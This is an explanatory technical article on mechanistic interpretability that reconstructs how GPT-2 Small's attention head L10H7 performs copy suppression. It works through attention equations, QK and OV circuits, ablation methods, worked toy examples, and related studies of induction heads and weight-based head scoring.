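# Explaining a single attention head completely: how it is done and how far the explanation reaches

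## What an attention head computes and what a complete account of it must contain

A language model such as GPT-2 takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Almost all such models are transformers, an architecture in which small units called attention heads carry information from earlier words to later ones. GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads, and the largest models have thousands.

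Training sets an attention head's weights, and researchers have to work out afterwards what those weights do. This is part of mechanistic interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Most studies in the field start from a narrow task and ask which parts of the model carry it out. A few start from one head and try to account for everything it does, on any text. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Copy Suppression* with L10H7, a head in GPT-2 Small (layer 10, head 7, both counted from zero). To their knowledge, theirs was the most comprehensive attempt up to then. They found that the head's main role is copy suppression, which means lowering the score of a token that earlier layers predict and that already appears in the text. Judging how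 complete such an account is requires knowing what a head computes and defining "complete".

### From text to next-token scores

GPT-2 first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. It looks up a vector of 768 numbers for each token, called the token's embedding, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each position that every later part of the model reads from and adds to.

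Twelve layers follow, each with twelve attention heads that run in parallel and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that transforms the vector at each position independently of the others. At the end, the unembedding, a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry, turns the final vector into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

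Every component adds its output to the residual stream rather than overwriting what is there, so the stream at any point is a plain sum. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) built most of their analysis in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* on this fact. When L10H7 reads a position, the vector there is the sum of two embeddings, 120 head outputs and 10 MLP outputs, and anyone who wants to know what the head reads has to deal with all of them.

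Layer normalisation complicates this simple picture slightly. Before each block reads the stream, and again before the unembedding, the model subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Elhage and colleagues show that one can fold everything except the division into the neighbouring weights. The division remains as a scaling factor that differs from position to position. Many studies leave normalisation out of their equations, as the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does. This omission is mostly harmless for finding which tokens a head favours, but it matters more for comparing exact magnitudes.

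### The equations of one head

A head in GPT-2 Small has four weight matrices. Three of them, W_Q, W_K and W_V, shrink a 768-number vector to 64 numbers, and the fourth, W_O, expands 64 numbers back to 768. Let xᵢ be the normalised stream vector at the destination, the position where the head will write, and xⱼ the one at a source, a position the head reads from. The source may be the destination itself or any earlier position, never a later one. The head forms a query at the destination and a key and a value at each source:

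qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ,  kⱼ = W_K xⱼ,  vⱼ = W_V xⱼ

The score of a source is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the head size so that scores do not grow with the number of dimensions:

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √64

Softmax over all permitted sources converts the scores to attention weights, which are positive and add up to one:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ), with m running over positions up to i

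Finally the head takes the weighted sum of the values, expands it, and adds the result to the stream at the destination:

h(x)ᵢ = W_O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Textbooks usually describe the last step differently, as stacking the results of all twelve heads and multiplying the stack by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that cutting this matrix into twelve blocks gives each head its own W_O and leaves the layer's output unchanged. The heads of a layer are therefore independent and additive, so it makes sense to speak of what a single head wrote.

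### Two circuits, both of low rank

The same paper regroups the four matrices into two products. Substituting the definitions of query, key and value gives

sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ / 8, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

h(x)ᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ, where W_OV = W_O W_V

The first product, the QK circuit, is a bilinear form, which takes two vectors, returns one number, and is linear in each vector separately. The score therefore splits into a sum over pairs of ingredients, one from the destination and one from the source. For L10H7, with 132 ingredients on each side, the sum has 17,424 terms. The second product, the OV circuit, is a linear map that takes a source vector and returns the vector the head writes at full attention. If the attention weights are recorded on one run and held fixed on a second, the head's output becomes a linear function of the vectors it reads. Apart from normalisation, softmax is the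 only nonlinear step.

The QK circuit determines where information comes from, and the OV circuit determines what the head does with it. For a given attention weight, the vector written to the destination depends only on the source. Elhage and colleagues show that this separation causes mistakes. A head that raises the logit of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at" must also raise the logit of "bay" after "keep … in", because the OV circuit acts on "keep" in the same way whichever preposition attends to it.

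W_QK and W_OV are both 768 by 768 matrices, with 589,824 entries each. Each is the product of two smaller matrices with an inner dimension of 64, so its rank is at most 64. The head's values therefore depend on at most 64 independent directions of the source vector, and its output lies in a 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream. Different heads can use different subspaces and interfere little with one another.

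Multiplying these matrices out to the vocabulary expresses their effects in terms of tokens. The product W_U W_OV W_E, where W_E is the embedding and W_U is the unembedding, has about 2.5 billion entries, each giving how much attending to a particular token would raise or lower a particular output token's logit. The corresponding table for the QK circuit gives a score for each pair of destination and source tokens. Only differences within a destination's row matter, because adding the same constant to every score in the row doesn't change the softmax output.

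These tables give a nearly complete account only of heads in the first layer. A later head reads a stream that earlier heads have added to, and their output can enter through its queries, keys or values. Elhage and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition. Position also complicates the tables. GPT-2 adds position information to the stream at the start. Most recent models, as Zhang and colleagues note, instead rotate the queries and keys inside each head, so the score for a pair of tokens also depends on the distance between them.

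### A head worked by hand

In this example, which leaves out normalisation, the model's stream has three numbers per position and the head has size one. The text is "love and", the destination is "and", and the two permitted sources are "love" and "and" itself. W_Q picks out the second number of a vector, W_K the first and W_V the third. W_O reverses the sign of its input and places it in the first slot. The query at "and" is 1.

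| Source token | Stream vector | Key | Score | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| love | (2, 0, 3) | 2 | 2 | 0.88 | 3 |
| and | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 1 |

The weights are exp(2) = 7.39 and exp(0) = 1, each divided by their sum, 8.39, which gives 0.88 and 0.12. The mixed value is 0.88 × 3 + 0.12 × 1 = 2.76, so the head writes (−2.76, 0, 0), and the stream at "and" changes from (0, 1, 1) to (−2.76, 1, 1). If the unembedding row for "love" is (1, 0, 0), the head lowers the logit of "love" as the next token by 2.76.

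Here W_QK has one non-zero entry, which multiplies the destination's second number by the source's first, and W_OV has one non-zero entry, −1. Both matrices have rank one because the head has size one. Reversing the sign of W_O would leave every attention weight unchanged but raise the logit of "love" by 2.76 instead.

### Tools for observing a head

The logit lens applies the unembedding to a vector from the middle of the model to show which next tokens score highest at that point. It works on the residual stream after any layer or on the output of a single head, where it shows which tokens the head promotes or demotes. Its weakness is that it assumes middle layers use the same directions as the last one. Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, tried it on GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model with 32 layers, and got no interpretable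 predictions before layer 21 on their sample passage. Their own method, which learns a correction for each layer, did better.

A head's direct effect is the part of its influence that reaches the unembedding through the residual stream without passing through later components. Its indirect effect passes through components that read what the head wrote. For L10H7, the only such components are the MLP in its own layer and the heads and MLP in layer 11. To separate the two effects, researchers rerun the model with the head's output altered along some paths and intact along others. The boundary between them is partly a convention. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which introduced this technique under the name path patching, counted routes through MLPs as direct and excluded only those through other heads.

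Ablation disables a component to see what changes. Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value, because later components may rely on the head's usual output as a constant background, and they found the results noisy. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a reference set of texts, so it removes only what varies. If the toy head above wrote (−0.50, 0, 0) on average, zero ablation would move the logit of "love" by 2.76 and mean ablation by 2.26. The result also depends on the reference set. Wang and colleagues, who were studying sentences about two people, averaged over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names, so that the average kept the grammar and lost the names. Resampling instead inserts the head's output from a different text. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Many Circuits,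 One Mechanism* that the choice between these methods can materially change the outcome, even which components seem to matter.

To say how much an ablation changed the model's predictions one needs a distance between probability distributions, and the usual choice is the KL divergence. For the original distribution π and the altered one π′ it is

D(π‖π′) = Σₜ π(t) log( π(t) / π′(t) ), summed over all tokens t

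The KL divergence is zero when the two models' predictions are identical. If the original model gives two tokens 50% each and the ablated model gives them 80% and 20%, the divergence is 0.22 (with natural logarithms). Any change in the predictions makes the divergence positive, so it doesn't show whether they got better or worse. The training loss, by contrast, depends only on the probability given to the token that actually came next, and it can go up on one text and down on another.

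A single vector in the stream mixes many concepts, probably because networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions. The last tool, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite such a vector as a weighted sum of learned directions, called features, plus an error term. Only a few features are active at a time. *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) uses these features to break an attention head's score into contributions from pairs, with one feature at the destination and one at the source. The weights fix the strength of each pairing in advance. The features don't come with names, so researchers usually name one by reading the texts that activate it most. Friedman and colleagues consider that procedure subjective and often incomplete or inaccurate.

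### What a complete account has to supply

A useful explanation of a head must be much shorter than its weights and still predict what the head does. In one sense the equations are already a complete account, because they reproduce the output of a GPT-2 Small head exactly once its roughly 197,000 weights are filled in. Elhage and colleagues had this kind of account for models with a single attention layer and no MLPs. They concluded that they understood such a model the way one understands a giant linear regression or a large database. No algorithmic mystery remained, but there was far too much in the model for anyone to hold in mind.

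McDougall and colleagues set out to explain what triggers a component and how it then affects the model's output, across the full variety of text the model was trained on. That aim requires the following.

1. The condition that activates the head, stated so that someone could check it on new text. It has to cover what must be present at the destination as well as at the source, and what the head does when the condition fails.

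2. The computation that leads from the condition to the output, traced through the QK and OV circuits. For any head above the first layer this includes where its inputs come from. An induction head, for instance, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. It can do so only because a head in an earlier layer has marked each position with the token before it.

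3. The effect on the output: which logits move, in which direction, how far, and whether directly or through later components. Even a familiar head can surprise here. Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and found induction heads whose output served later heads as a pointer to a position in the sentence, with no copying of tokens involved.

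4. The range of text on which all this holds. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates. L10H7 appears in their results as a head that works against the correct name, which is true of those sentences and gives no hint of what it does in text without names.

5. A measured share of the head's behaviour that the explanation covers. McDougall and colleagues arrive at 76.9% for L10H7, by comparing the damage done when only the explained behaviour survives with the damage done by mean-ablating the head's direct effect. Such figures depend heavily on how much unexplained machinery the test leaves running. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested sets of connections that were supposed to carry out a copying task. When they kept every outgoing connection of the chosen components and not just the selected ones, apparent accuracy rose by as much as 85 percentage points.

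6. A description of what remains. A good score can hide a large remainder: the 26 heads in the explanation by Wang and colleagues achieve 87% of the full model's performance on the Mary-and-John task, yet by searching for the worst case they found groups of heads whose removal made explanation and model diverge by nearly as much as the whole effect under study. For L10H7, McDougall and colleagues state openly that they cannot say precisely when copy suppression switches on or how strongly.

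### Why a label from the attention pattern falls short

The older and much quicker way to explain a head is to plot its attention weights on some sample texts and name it after the pattern in the plot. Early work on transformers treated these plots as direct explanations of a model's decisions. Critics then showed that this assumption fails, and the discussion moved on to the distinction between plausible explanations and those faithful to the computation. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews this history. An attention pattern is useful for forming a hypothesis about the activating condition, but it can mislead even there, and it gives almost no information about the other requirements.

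Attention weights must add up to one, so even when a head has little to contribute, its attention must go somewhere, often to the first position. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) cites a measurement on Meta's Llama-3 405B in which almost 80% of attention fell on the marker that opens the text. Researchers usually interpret this as a resting state in which the head does almost nothing. A plot of raw weights would make the marker look like the most important token in every document. Elhage and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each weight by the length of the value vector at that source, which is small at resting positions.

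A complete account must also include the direction in which a head writes. On the Mary-and-John sentences, Wang and colleagues found three heads, which they called Name Movers, that attend to the correct name and raise its logit. Two other heads, L10H7 and L11H10, share all the properties of the Name Movers, including where they attend, except that they write in the opposite direction. Labelling heads by attention alone would therefore put all five in one class. To confirm the difference, Wang and colleagues fed names through each head's OV circuit with the sign reversed and checked whether the name came out among the five highest logits. It did 98% of the time for these two heads, against 12% for an average head.

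The same holds in a much larger and more recent model. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) measured how strongly each head in Alibaba's Qwen3-14B concentrated its attention on the lines for the entry the model went on to choose from a long list in its prompt. Heads that worked against the choice attended to those lines almost as selectively as heads that worked for it. This evidence is only descriptive, since the study did not intervene on attention, but labels based on attention patterns also rest only on description.

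## Finding a head's main role on ordinary text

Researchers usually form a hypothesis about a head after seeing it behave oddly in a narrow experiment. L10H7 behaved oddly in two such experiments, one on sentences about people and one on random text, and each result could be explained separately. McDougall and colleagues then studied the head on ordinary web text and found a single rule that accounts for both results.

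### The name task

The Mary-and-John sentences belong to the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Each sentence names two people, repeats one of the names as the subject of a second clause, and stops just before the indirect object. The correct next word is the name that has appeared only once. Wang and colleagues scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 Small's average logit difference is 3.56. The model gives the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, and the correct name's average probability is 49%.

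Wang and colleagues then used path patching to measure each head's direct effect on this score. Replacing a Name Mover's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names lowered the logit difference, but the same replacement raised it for L10H7 and L11H10. They called these two heads, which push against the right name, negative name movers. Their effect is fairly strong. When only the 26 heads in the explanation work normally, removing these two raises the logit difference from about 3.1 to 4.07.

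Wang and colleagues speculated that training produces heads that make the right answer less likely because these heads help the model hedge. Confident mistakes greatly increase the training loss, so making the model slightly less confident everywhere might lower the loss overall.

A head's role on one task can also depend on the model and the stage of training. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) followed IOI through the training of Pythia, a family of open models with many saved checkpoints. In the fully trained 160-million-parameter model, the suppressing head they studied helps by lowering the score of the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. At step 2,000 of training, when the model picked the right name only 31.7% of the time, the same head put less than 1% of its attention on the repeated mention. It is therefore inaccurate to describe suppressing heads in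 general as working against the right answer.

### Induction and anti-induction heads

The second experiment concerns induction heads, the best-known type of attention head. In text of the form A B … A, such as "Barack Obama … Barack", an induction head attends from the second A to B and raises the logit of B. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define the type by two properties, which they measure on a random sequence of tokens followed by its repeat:

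- Prefix matching: the head attends to the token that came after an earlier occurrence of the current one.
- Copying: the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

The tokens are random so that only the repetition predicts the next token. On real text, a head could score well by attending to any earlier word that would fit the sentence. An induction head has no special architecture and arises from ordinary training, even in the two-layer model studied in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), which has one head per layer and no MLPs.

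The definition covers only some induction heads. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second kind that copies whole words rather than single tokens. When they ablated the token-level kind, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly. The simple rule doesn't fully describe token-level heads either. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced the attention of an induction head in a two-layer model with a fixed rule that attends to exact A B … A matches and otherwise to the first token. This recovered about 65% of the loss difference that ablating the head causes. Adding matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%.

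In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues also found a few heads that match prefixes well but have a negative copying score. After "Barack Obama … Barack", such a head attends to "Obama" and lowers its logit as the next token. Olsson and colleagues listed these heads as an unexplained curiosity, and McDougall and colleagues later named them anti-induction heads.

Wang and colleagues had already seen a sign that the two oddities were connected. They ran GPT-2 Small on sequences of 100 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. Most of the Name Movers also pushed towards the correct next token on these sequences, and the Negative Name Movers pushed against it. Random text contains no indirect objects, so L10H7's behaviour cannot depend on them.

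### The study on web text

McDougall and colleagues next studied L10H7 on ordinary text instead of a chosen task, using OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. They mean-ablated the head's effect on the output and measured how much the loss changed on each next-token prediction. They then ranked the predictions by how much the head had reduced the loss and sampled from the top 5%, which account for half of the head's total loss-reducing effect.

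They saw copy suppression in the sample, which they define in three steps. To count cases, they turned each step into a condition that a program can check.

| Step | Definition | Condition in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Prior copying | Earlier components predict a token that already appears in the text | The logit lens, applied to the head's input, ranks that token among the ten likeliest |
| Attention | The head attends back to the earlier occurrence of that token | The token is one of the two that receive most of the head's attention |
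| Suppression | The head writes to the output so as to lower that token's logit | The token is among the ten whose logits the head lowers most |

All three conditions held for 80% of the sampled completions. The first is fairly easy to meet, because in a long document the ten most likely next tokens will often include a comma or a "the" that has occurred before. The third is much harder, because only ten of about 50,000 tokens can meet it. The same token must also meet all three, which makes a chance match unlikely. But McDougall and colleagues give no rate for completions drawn at random, so the 80% has no baseline.

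Their examples are mundane:

| Text so far | Token the head suppresses | Token that came next |
|---|---|---|
| Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess | Adobe | passwords |
| tourist area in Beijing. A university in | Beijing | Northeastern |
| successfully stopped cocaine and | cocaine | alcohol |

In each case a word from the text is a tempting guess for the next token, and the guess is wrong.

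### "All's fair in love and"

The standard example is the proverb "All's fair in love and war". The destination is "and", where the model has to predict the next word.

By layer 10, earlier components have copied "love" into the residual stream at "and" as a prediction for the next word. L10H7 attends from "and" to the earlier "love" and writes a vector pointing away from the unembedding of "love". This lowers the token's logit, and "war" becomes the top prediction. When the head is ablated, the model continues with "love and love", as McDougall, Conmy and Rushing show in a blog post accompanying the paper.

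The head can lower the loss on "war" without any information about "war". Suppose, with invented numbers, that only two tokens matter and that without the head "love" has a logit of 10 and "war" a logit of 9.5. Softmax then gives "love" 62% and "war" 38%. If the head lowers the logit of "love" by 1.5, the probabilities become 27% and 73%. The loss on "war" falls from 0.97 to 0.31, although the logit of "war" hasn't changed.

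By the same arithmetic, the head would have raised the loss from 0.47 to 1.31 if the text had continued with "love".

### Direct and indirect paths

A rule about which logits L10H7 lowers would miss the head's main role if most of its influence were indirect, so McDougall and colleagues mean-ablated its direct and indirect paths separately. Ablating the direct path raised the average loss on OpenWebText by 0.0102, and ablating all the indirect paths raised it by 0.0016.

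These numbers are small compared with GPT-2 Small's average loss of about 3.03. They are averages over every token, including the many on which the head does almost nothing. A rise of 0.0102 means that, without the direct output of this one head out of 144, the model gives the actual next token a probability about 1% lower on (geometric) average.

The direct effect is more than six times the indirect effect, so explaining the direct path would cover most of the head's contribution to the model's performance. The direct path is also much easier to explain, because no later component alters the head's output.

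About half of the small indirect effect turns out to involve copy suppression as well. When McDougall and colleagues left the connection from L10H7 to L11H10 intact and cut only the other indirect paths, the loss rose by 0.0008 instead of 0.0016. L11H10 suppresses copies too. Normally L10H7 has already lowered the copied token, so L11H10 has less left to do. Cutting the connection hides this from L11H10, and the two heads together suppress too much. (The same dependence makes L11H10 compensate when L10H7 is missing, a form of self-repair.)

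### One rule for both tasks

Copy suppression predicts both of the earlier findings. On IOI, two of the three Name Movers are in layer 9, so "Mary" is already a strong prediction in the stream that L10H7 reads. "Mary" also appears earlier in the sentence, so L10H7 attends to it there and lowers its logit, though not by enough to change the model's answer. On repeated random text, induction heads in layers 5 and 6 predict the repeated token, and L10H7 lowers its logit in the same way. The researchers built both tasks so that the copied token is correct, which is why L10H7 appears to make mistakes on them even though it usually corrects mistakes.

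If this is right, heads that push against the right name on IOI should also push against the repeated token on random text. McDougall and colleagues scored each head on both tasks by taking its direct effect on the correct token and reversing the sign, so a positive score means the head pushes against that token. They scored heads from GPT-2 models, Pythia models and a set of small models called SoLU, after the activation function in their MLPs. Among heads with positive scores on both tasks, the two scores were strongly correlated. McDougall and colleagues add in the 2023 preprint that L10H7 ranked above every other head on both.

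I would not lean too hard on the correlation by itself.

McDougall and colleagues report no coefficient, and looking only at heads where both scores are positive leaves out any head that does just one of the two jobs. They did find such heads when they compared anti-induction scores with suppression on OpenWebText. The case for L10H7 is stronger, because it leads on two tasks whose only common feature is that the predicted token already appears in the text.

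A third narrow task fits the same pattern. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 Small prompts that state a falsehood and then repeat the sentence without its last word, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model repeated the false word in 96% of 10,000 cases. The heads that favoured the true answer mainly lowered the score of "Google" and did little to raise that of "Apple". Copy suppression would produce the same result without any information about who made the iPhone, so the result doesn't show that these heads check facts.

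### What the sample leaves out

The top 5% of completions account for half of the head's useful effect, and the other half is spread in small amounts over the remaining 95%. If the cases that met the three conditions had effects of typical size for the sample, they would account for about 40% of the useful effect (80% of one half). The head could be doing something quite different in that 95%, and this sample would not show it.

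The ranking also picks only completions where removing the head raised the loss, so it leaves out those where removing it lowers the loss. McDougall and colleagues found almost as many completions on which L10H7 does harm as completions on which it helps. Most heads in layers 9 to 11 also have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of completions. Copy suppression predicts some of L10H7's harm, as in the text that really does continue with "love". But a sample of the completions where the head helps most cannot show whether the harm elsewhere comes from copy suppression or from some other behaviour.

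The researchers' method of refining their hypothesis has a similar bias. In the blog post, McDougall and colleagues describe repeatedly running a version of the head that kept only copy suppression on OpenWebText and looking for failures. They revised this version when it missed a case that clearly looked like copy suppression, and stopped when it caught all such cases. This process is useful for refining a rule the researchers already have in mind, but is a poor way to discover a second one.

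A later measurement suggests how much the tail matters. When McDougall and colleagues kept only the copy-suppressing part of L10H7, the model retained 82% of the head's net effect on loss. In that net figure, gains on some completions cancel losses on others. When they counted the absolute size of every change instead, the share fell to 45%. They attributed the drop mainly to the many completions on which the head is of little use to the model.

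## What the head writes: reading its output from the weights

In the web-text sample, L10H7 suppresses tokens in the cases where it helps most. The head's weights provide a separate check because they determine what it would write after attending to any token in the vocabulary, including tokens that rarely appear in sampled text. McDougall and colleagues made this check with a single large matrix built from the OV circuit.

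### From the OV circuit to a table of tokens

The head's output at destination i is the sum Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ. Three simplifications turn this into a table of tokens:

- The head gives all its attention to one source, so the sum shrinks to the single term W_OV xⱼ.
- The source position holds information about its own token t and nothing else, so a fixed vector eₜ can stand in for xⱼ.
- The calculation ignores normalisation, so the unembedding W_U converts the head's output directly into logits.

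Attending to token t then adds W_U W_OV eₜ to the logits. Over the whole vocabulary this gives the table that Elhage and colleagues built from the OV circuit, with the choice of token vector left open:

M = W_U W_OV E, where E has one column eₜ for each token in the vocabulary

The column for "love" shows how much full attention to "love" would raise or lower each of the roughly 50,000 logits. The diagonal entry is the effect on "love" itself. In a head that copies, the diagonal entries should be the largest in their columns, and in a head that suppresses copies, they should be the most negative.

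Two of the simplifications matter little if we look only at the order of the entries in a column. A smaller attention weight only rescales the whole column, as does normalisation once it is reduced to its division step. Order is also the right thing to look at, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. The assumption about context is more serious, because by layer 10 the vector at "love" has passed through ten layers and may contain a lot of information about the words before it.

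### A three-token example

Suppose a model has only three tokens and two numbers per position. The vectors eₜ are (1, 0) for "love", (0, 1) for "war" and (1, 1) for "and". The unembedding rows are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0.5, 0.5). One head's W_OV leaves its input unchanged, and the other head's W_OV reverses its input's sign.

| Head | Logit affected | Attending to "love" | Attending to "war" | Attending to "and" |
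|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | love | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Copying | war | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Copying | and | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Suppressing | love | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Suppressing | war | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Suppressing | and | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

Each entry is the dot product of an unembedding row with the vector the head writes. For "love" attending to "love" in the copying head, the entry is (2, 0) · (1, 0) = 2.

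Both heads act as expected on "love" and "war" but not on "and". The unembedding row for "and" has a small norm, so a head's output changes that token's logit only a little. When the suppressing head attends to "and", the logit of "and" falls by 1 while those of "love" and "war" fall by 2 each, so "and" becomes more likely.

### Which vector should represent a token

The obvious choice for eₜ is the token's embedding. McDougall and colleagues instead feed the embedding through the model's first MLP, with attention ablated so that no other token can leak in, and use what comes out. They call this the effective embedding. (Their main text means the MLP's output alone, though one appendix uses the term for that output plus the raw embedding.)

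The reason is that GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix for its embedding and its unembedding. If no layers stood between the two, the table of logits would be symmetric, so "Barack" would raise the logit for "Obama" exactly as much as "Obama" raises the logit for "Barack". English doesn't have this symmetry, so the model has to change a token's vector somewhere before predicting from it. Wang and colleagues had already found that the first MLP's output often matters more than the embedding when a later component depends on which token is at a position.

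A deletion experiment gives more direct evidence that the effective embedding is a reasonable input for L10H7. McDougall and colleagues took 3,000 OpenWebText documents of at least 1,024 tokens and subtracted the raw embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP had added its output. The average loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044, although one would expect removing every token's original vector to raise it. The preprint credits Ryan Greenblatt with first noticing this. The experiment tested the model as a whole, so it doesn't prove that L10H7 reads nothing else.

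### The result for L10H7

For 84.70% of tokens in the vocabulary, the diagonal entry is among the ten most negative in its column. A randomly placed entry would be among them in about one column in 5,000. For 98.86% of tokens, the diagonal entry is in the bottom 5% of its column, a much looser condition that about 2,500 entries per column meet.

McDougall and colleagues tested whether the table describes what the head does on real text. They ran GPT-2 Small on OpenWebText and selected every pair of source and destination tokens with an attention weight above 10%. For each pair, they took the vector that the head moved from the source, including any information from context, and ranked its direct effects on the logits. The source token was among the ten most suppressed tokens in 78.24% of pairs.

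This figure and the 84.70% weight tokens differently. The table counts a rare word fragment as much as a common noun, while the count on real text gives more weight to tokens the head attends to often. The two figures need not agree, and the six-point gap between them is small. I take this as good evidence that context at the source changes the head's output only modestly.

### Function words escape

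Most of the tokens at the bottom of the list are function words: " of", " that", " their", " the", " in", " to", " a", " it". An appendix gives a second count, in which the head suppresses 92.59% of the vocabulary, leaving 3,724 tokens, but it doesn't define the cutoff. A random sample of those 3,724 includes "plainly", "utterly", "Before" and "obtaining", and few nouns.

The "and" in the toy example suggests a mechanical reason. McDougall and colleagues report that function words in GPT-2 Small tend to have shorter unembedding vectors than the average token, so the same push moves their logits less. The head may also have little to correct for these words. Seeing "the" in a text hardly changes the chance of another "the", so earlier layers have no reason to copy it. A word like "Beijing" is more likely to appear again once it has appeared, and a model can easily overestimate how much more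 likely.

The function-word exceptions don't reveal why training produces such heads, because they fit all three explanations that McDougall and colleagues consider. The heads may curb overconfidence, undo naive copying, or cancel a tendency to predict the current token again, which comes from sharing one matrix between embedding and unembedding.

### Related words go down too

In 42.00% of pairs, the source token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but was not the most suppressed. If the 78.24% figure covers the same pairs, the token the head attends to is the one it suppresses most in only about 36% of cases.

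McDougall and colleagues looked at which token came first instead, and in 90% of these cases it was a variant of the source.

| Source token | Most suppressed token | Token that came next | How the two are related |
|---|---|---|---|
| prisons | prison | - | Singular and plural |
| Wrap | wrapping | sealing | Same root |
| keley | Berkeley | California | Fragment and whole word |
| VR | VR, with a leading space | reality | Spacing |

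The last two rows result from how GPT-2 splits text. Its vocabulary has separate entries for a word with and without a leading space, and "Berkeley" is one token after a space but two, "Ber" and "keley", without one.

Similar tokens have similar vectors, so lowering one token's logit also lowers the other's to some extent. The average cosine similarity between the source and the related token that ranked first was 0.520, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. That explains why "prison" falls when the head attends to "prisons", but not why it falls further than "prisons" does. If the head wrote in exactly the opposite direction to the unembedding of "prisons", then at a similarity of 0.520 the vector for "prison" would have to be nearly twice as long as the one for "prisons" for its logit to drop more.

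McDougall and colleagues therefore suspect that the head's real rule is "semantic copy suppression", in which it lowers the attended token and everything related to it. This would make the head more useful, since the model's wrong guess is often another form of a word in the text. The name "semantic" is broader than their rules for relatedness, which cover capitals, spaces, plurals, shared roots and word fragments, but not synonyms. The broader rule also affects the 76.9% figure, because the test that produced this figure keeps only the part of the head's output that points against the source token's own unembedding.

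### Scoring every head in a model

McDougall and colleagues used the matrix to check a hypothesis they already had about one head. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, start from the matrix instead. They apply their method, MAPS, to all the heads of a model without running the model on any text. MAPS uses the first MLP's output as the token vector in five of the six models they study, but the raw embedding worked better in Llama-3.1 70B.

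MAPS describes a possible job for a head as a relation, which is a list of token pairs such as (France, Paris) and (Egypt, Cairo). The head's score for a relation R with the list D is

φ(R) = (number of pairs (s, t) in D with t among the k highest entries in the column for s) / (number of pairs in D)

For GPT-2 models, k is 10, or 1 for copying. Reversing all the signs in the matrix gives a score for suppressing the same relation. Elhelo and Geva count a head as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15%. Because this is a low threshold, they also tested random matrices with the same mean and spread as the trained ones. In GPT-2 XL, 5 of the 1,200 random matrices passed, compared with 250 of the trained heads. No random matrix passed in the other models.

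They then tested whether the scores match what the heads do when the model runs. For each pair, they gave the model prompts such as "This is a document about England" and checked whether each head's output favoured "London". When the head could attend only to the word in question, the correlation between these results and the scores from the weights was between 0.71 and 0.95 for most of their 20 relations in Llama-3.1 8B. With normal attention the correlation often stayed as high, but for mapping a word to its last letter it fell from 0.67 to 0.36.

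Removing heads gave a more direct test. Pythia 12B names a country's capital correctly 97% of the time. Removing the 75 heads that scored highest for this relation reduced its accuracy to 0%, while removing random heads left it at 95%. The effect was weaker in some other cases. For example, removing 133 heads for mapping countries to languages from Llama-3.1 70B lowered its accuracy on that task only from 96% to 90%.

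In GPT-2 Small, MAPS classes L10H7 and L11H10 as suppressors of names, which agrees with the earlier work. By its scores, both heads also implement many other relations. I don't think this is much of a problem for the claim that L10H7 has one main role. A head that suppresses "France" and everything near it will also suppress "French" and "Paris", and so score as a suppressor of languages and capitals. Comparing heads with random matrices doesn't rule this out, because the random matrices neither copy nor suppress anything. A high score therefore shows that a head's output affects a relation, but the head may be doing something simpler than implementing that relation.

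The output matrix shows what a head would write if it attended to a token, but the head may not attend to that token. According to its weights, head L8H11 copies 88% of names. In practice, it copies 23% when the prompt is "This is a document about" followed by a name, and 92% when the prompt consists of names repeated after an arrow.

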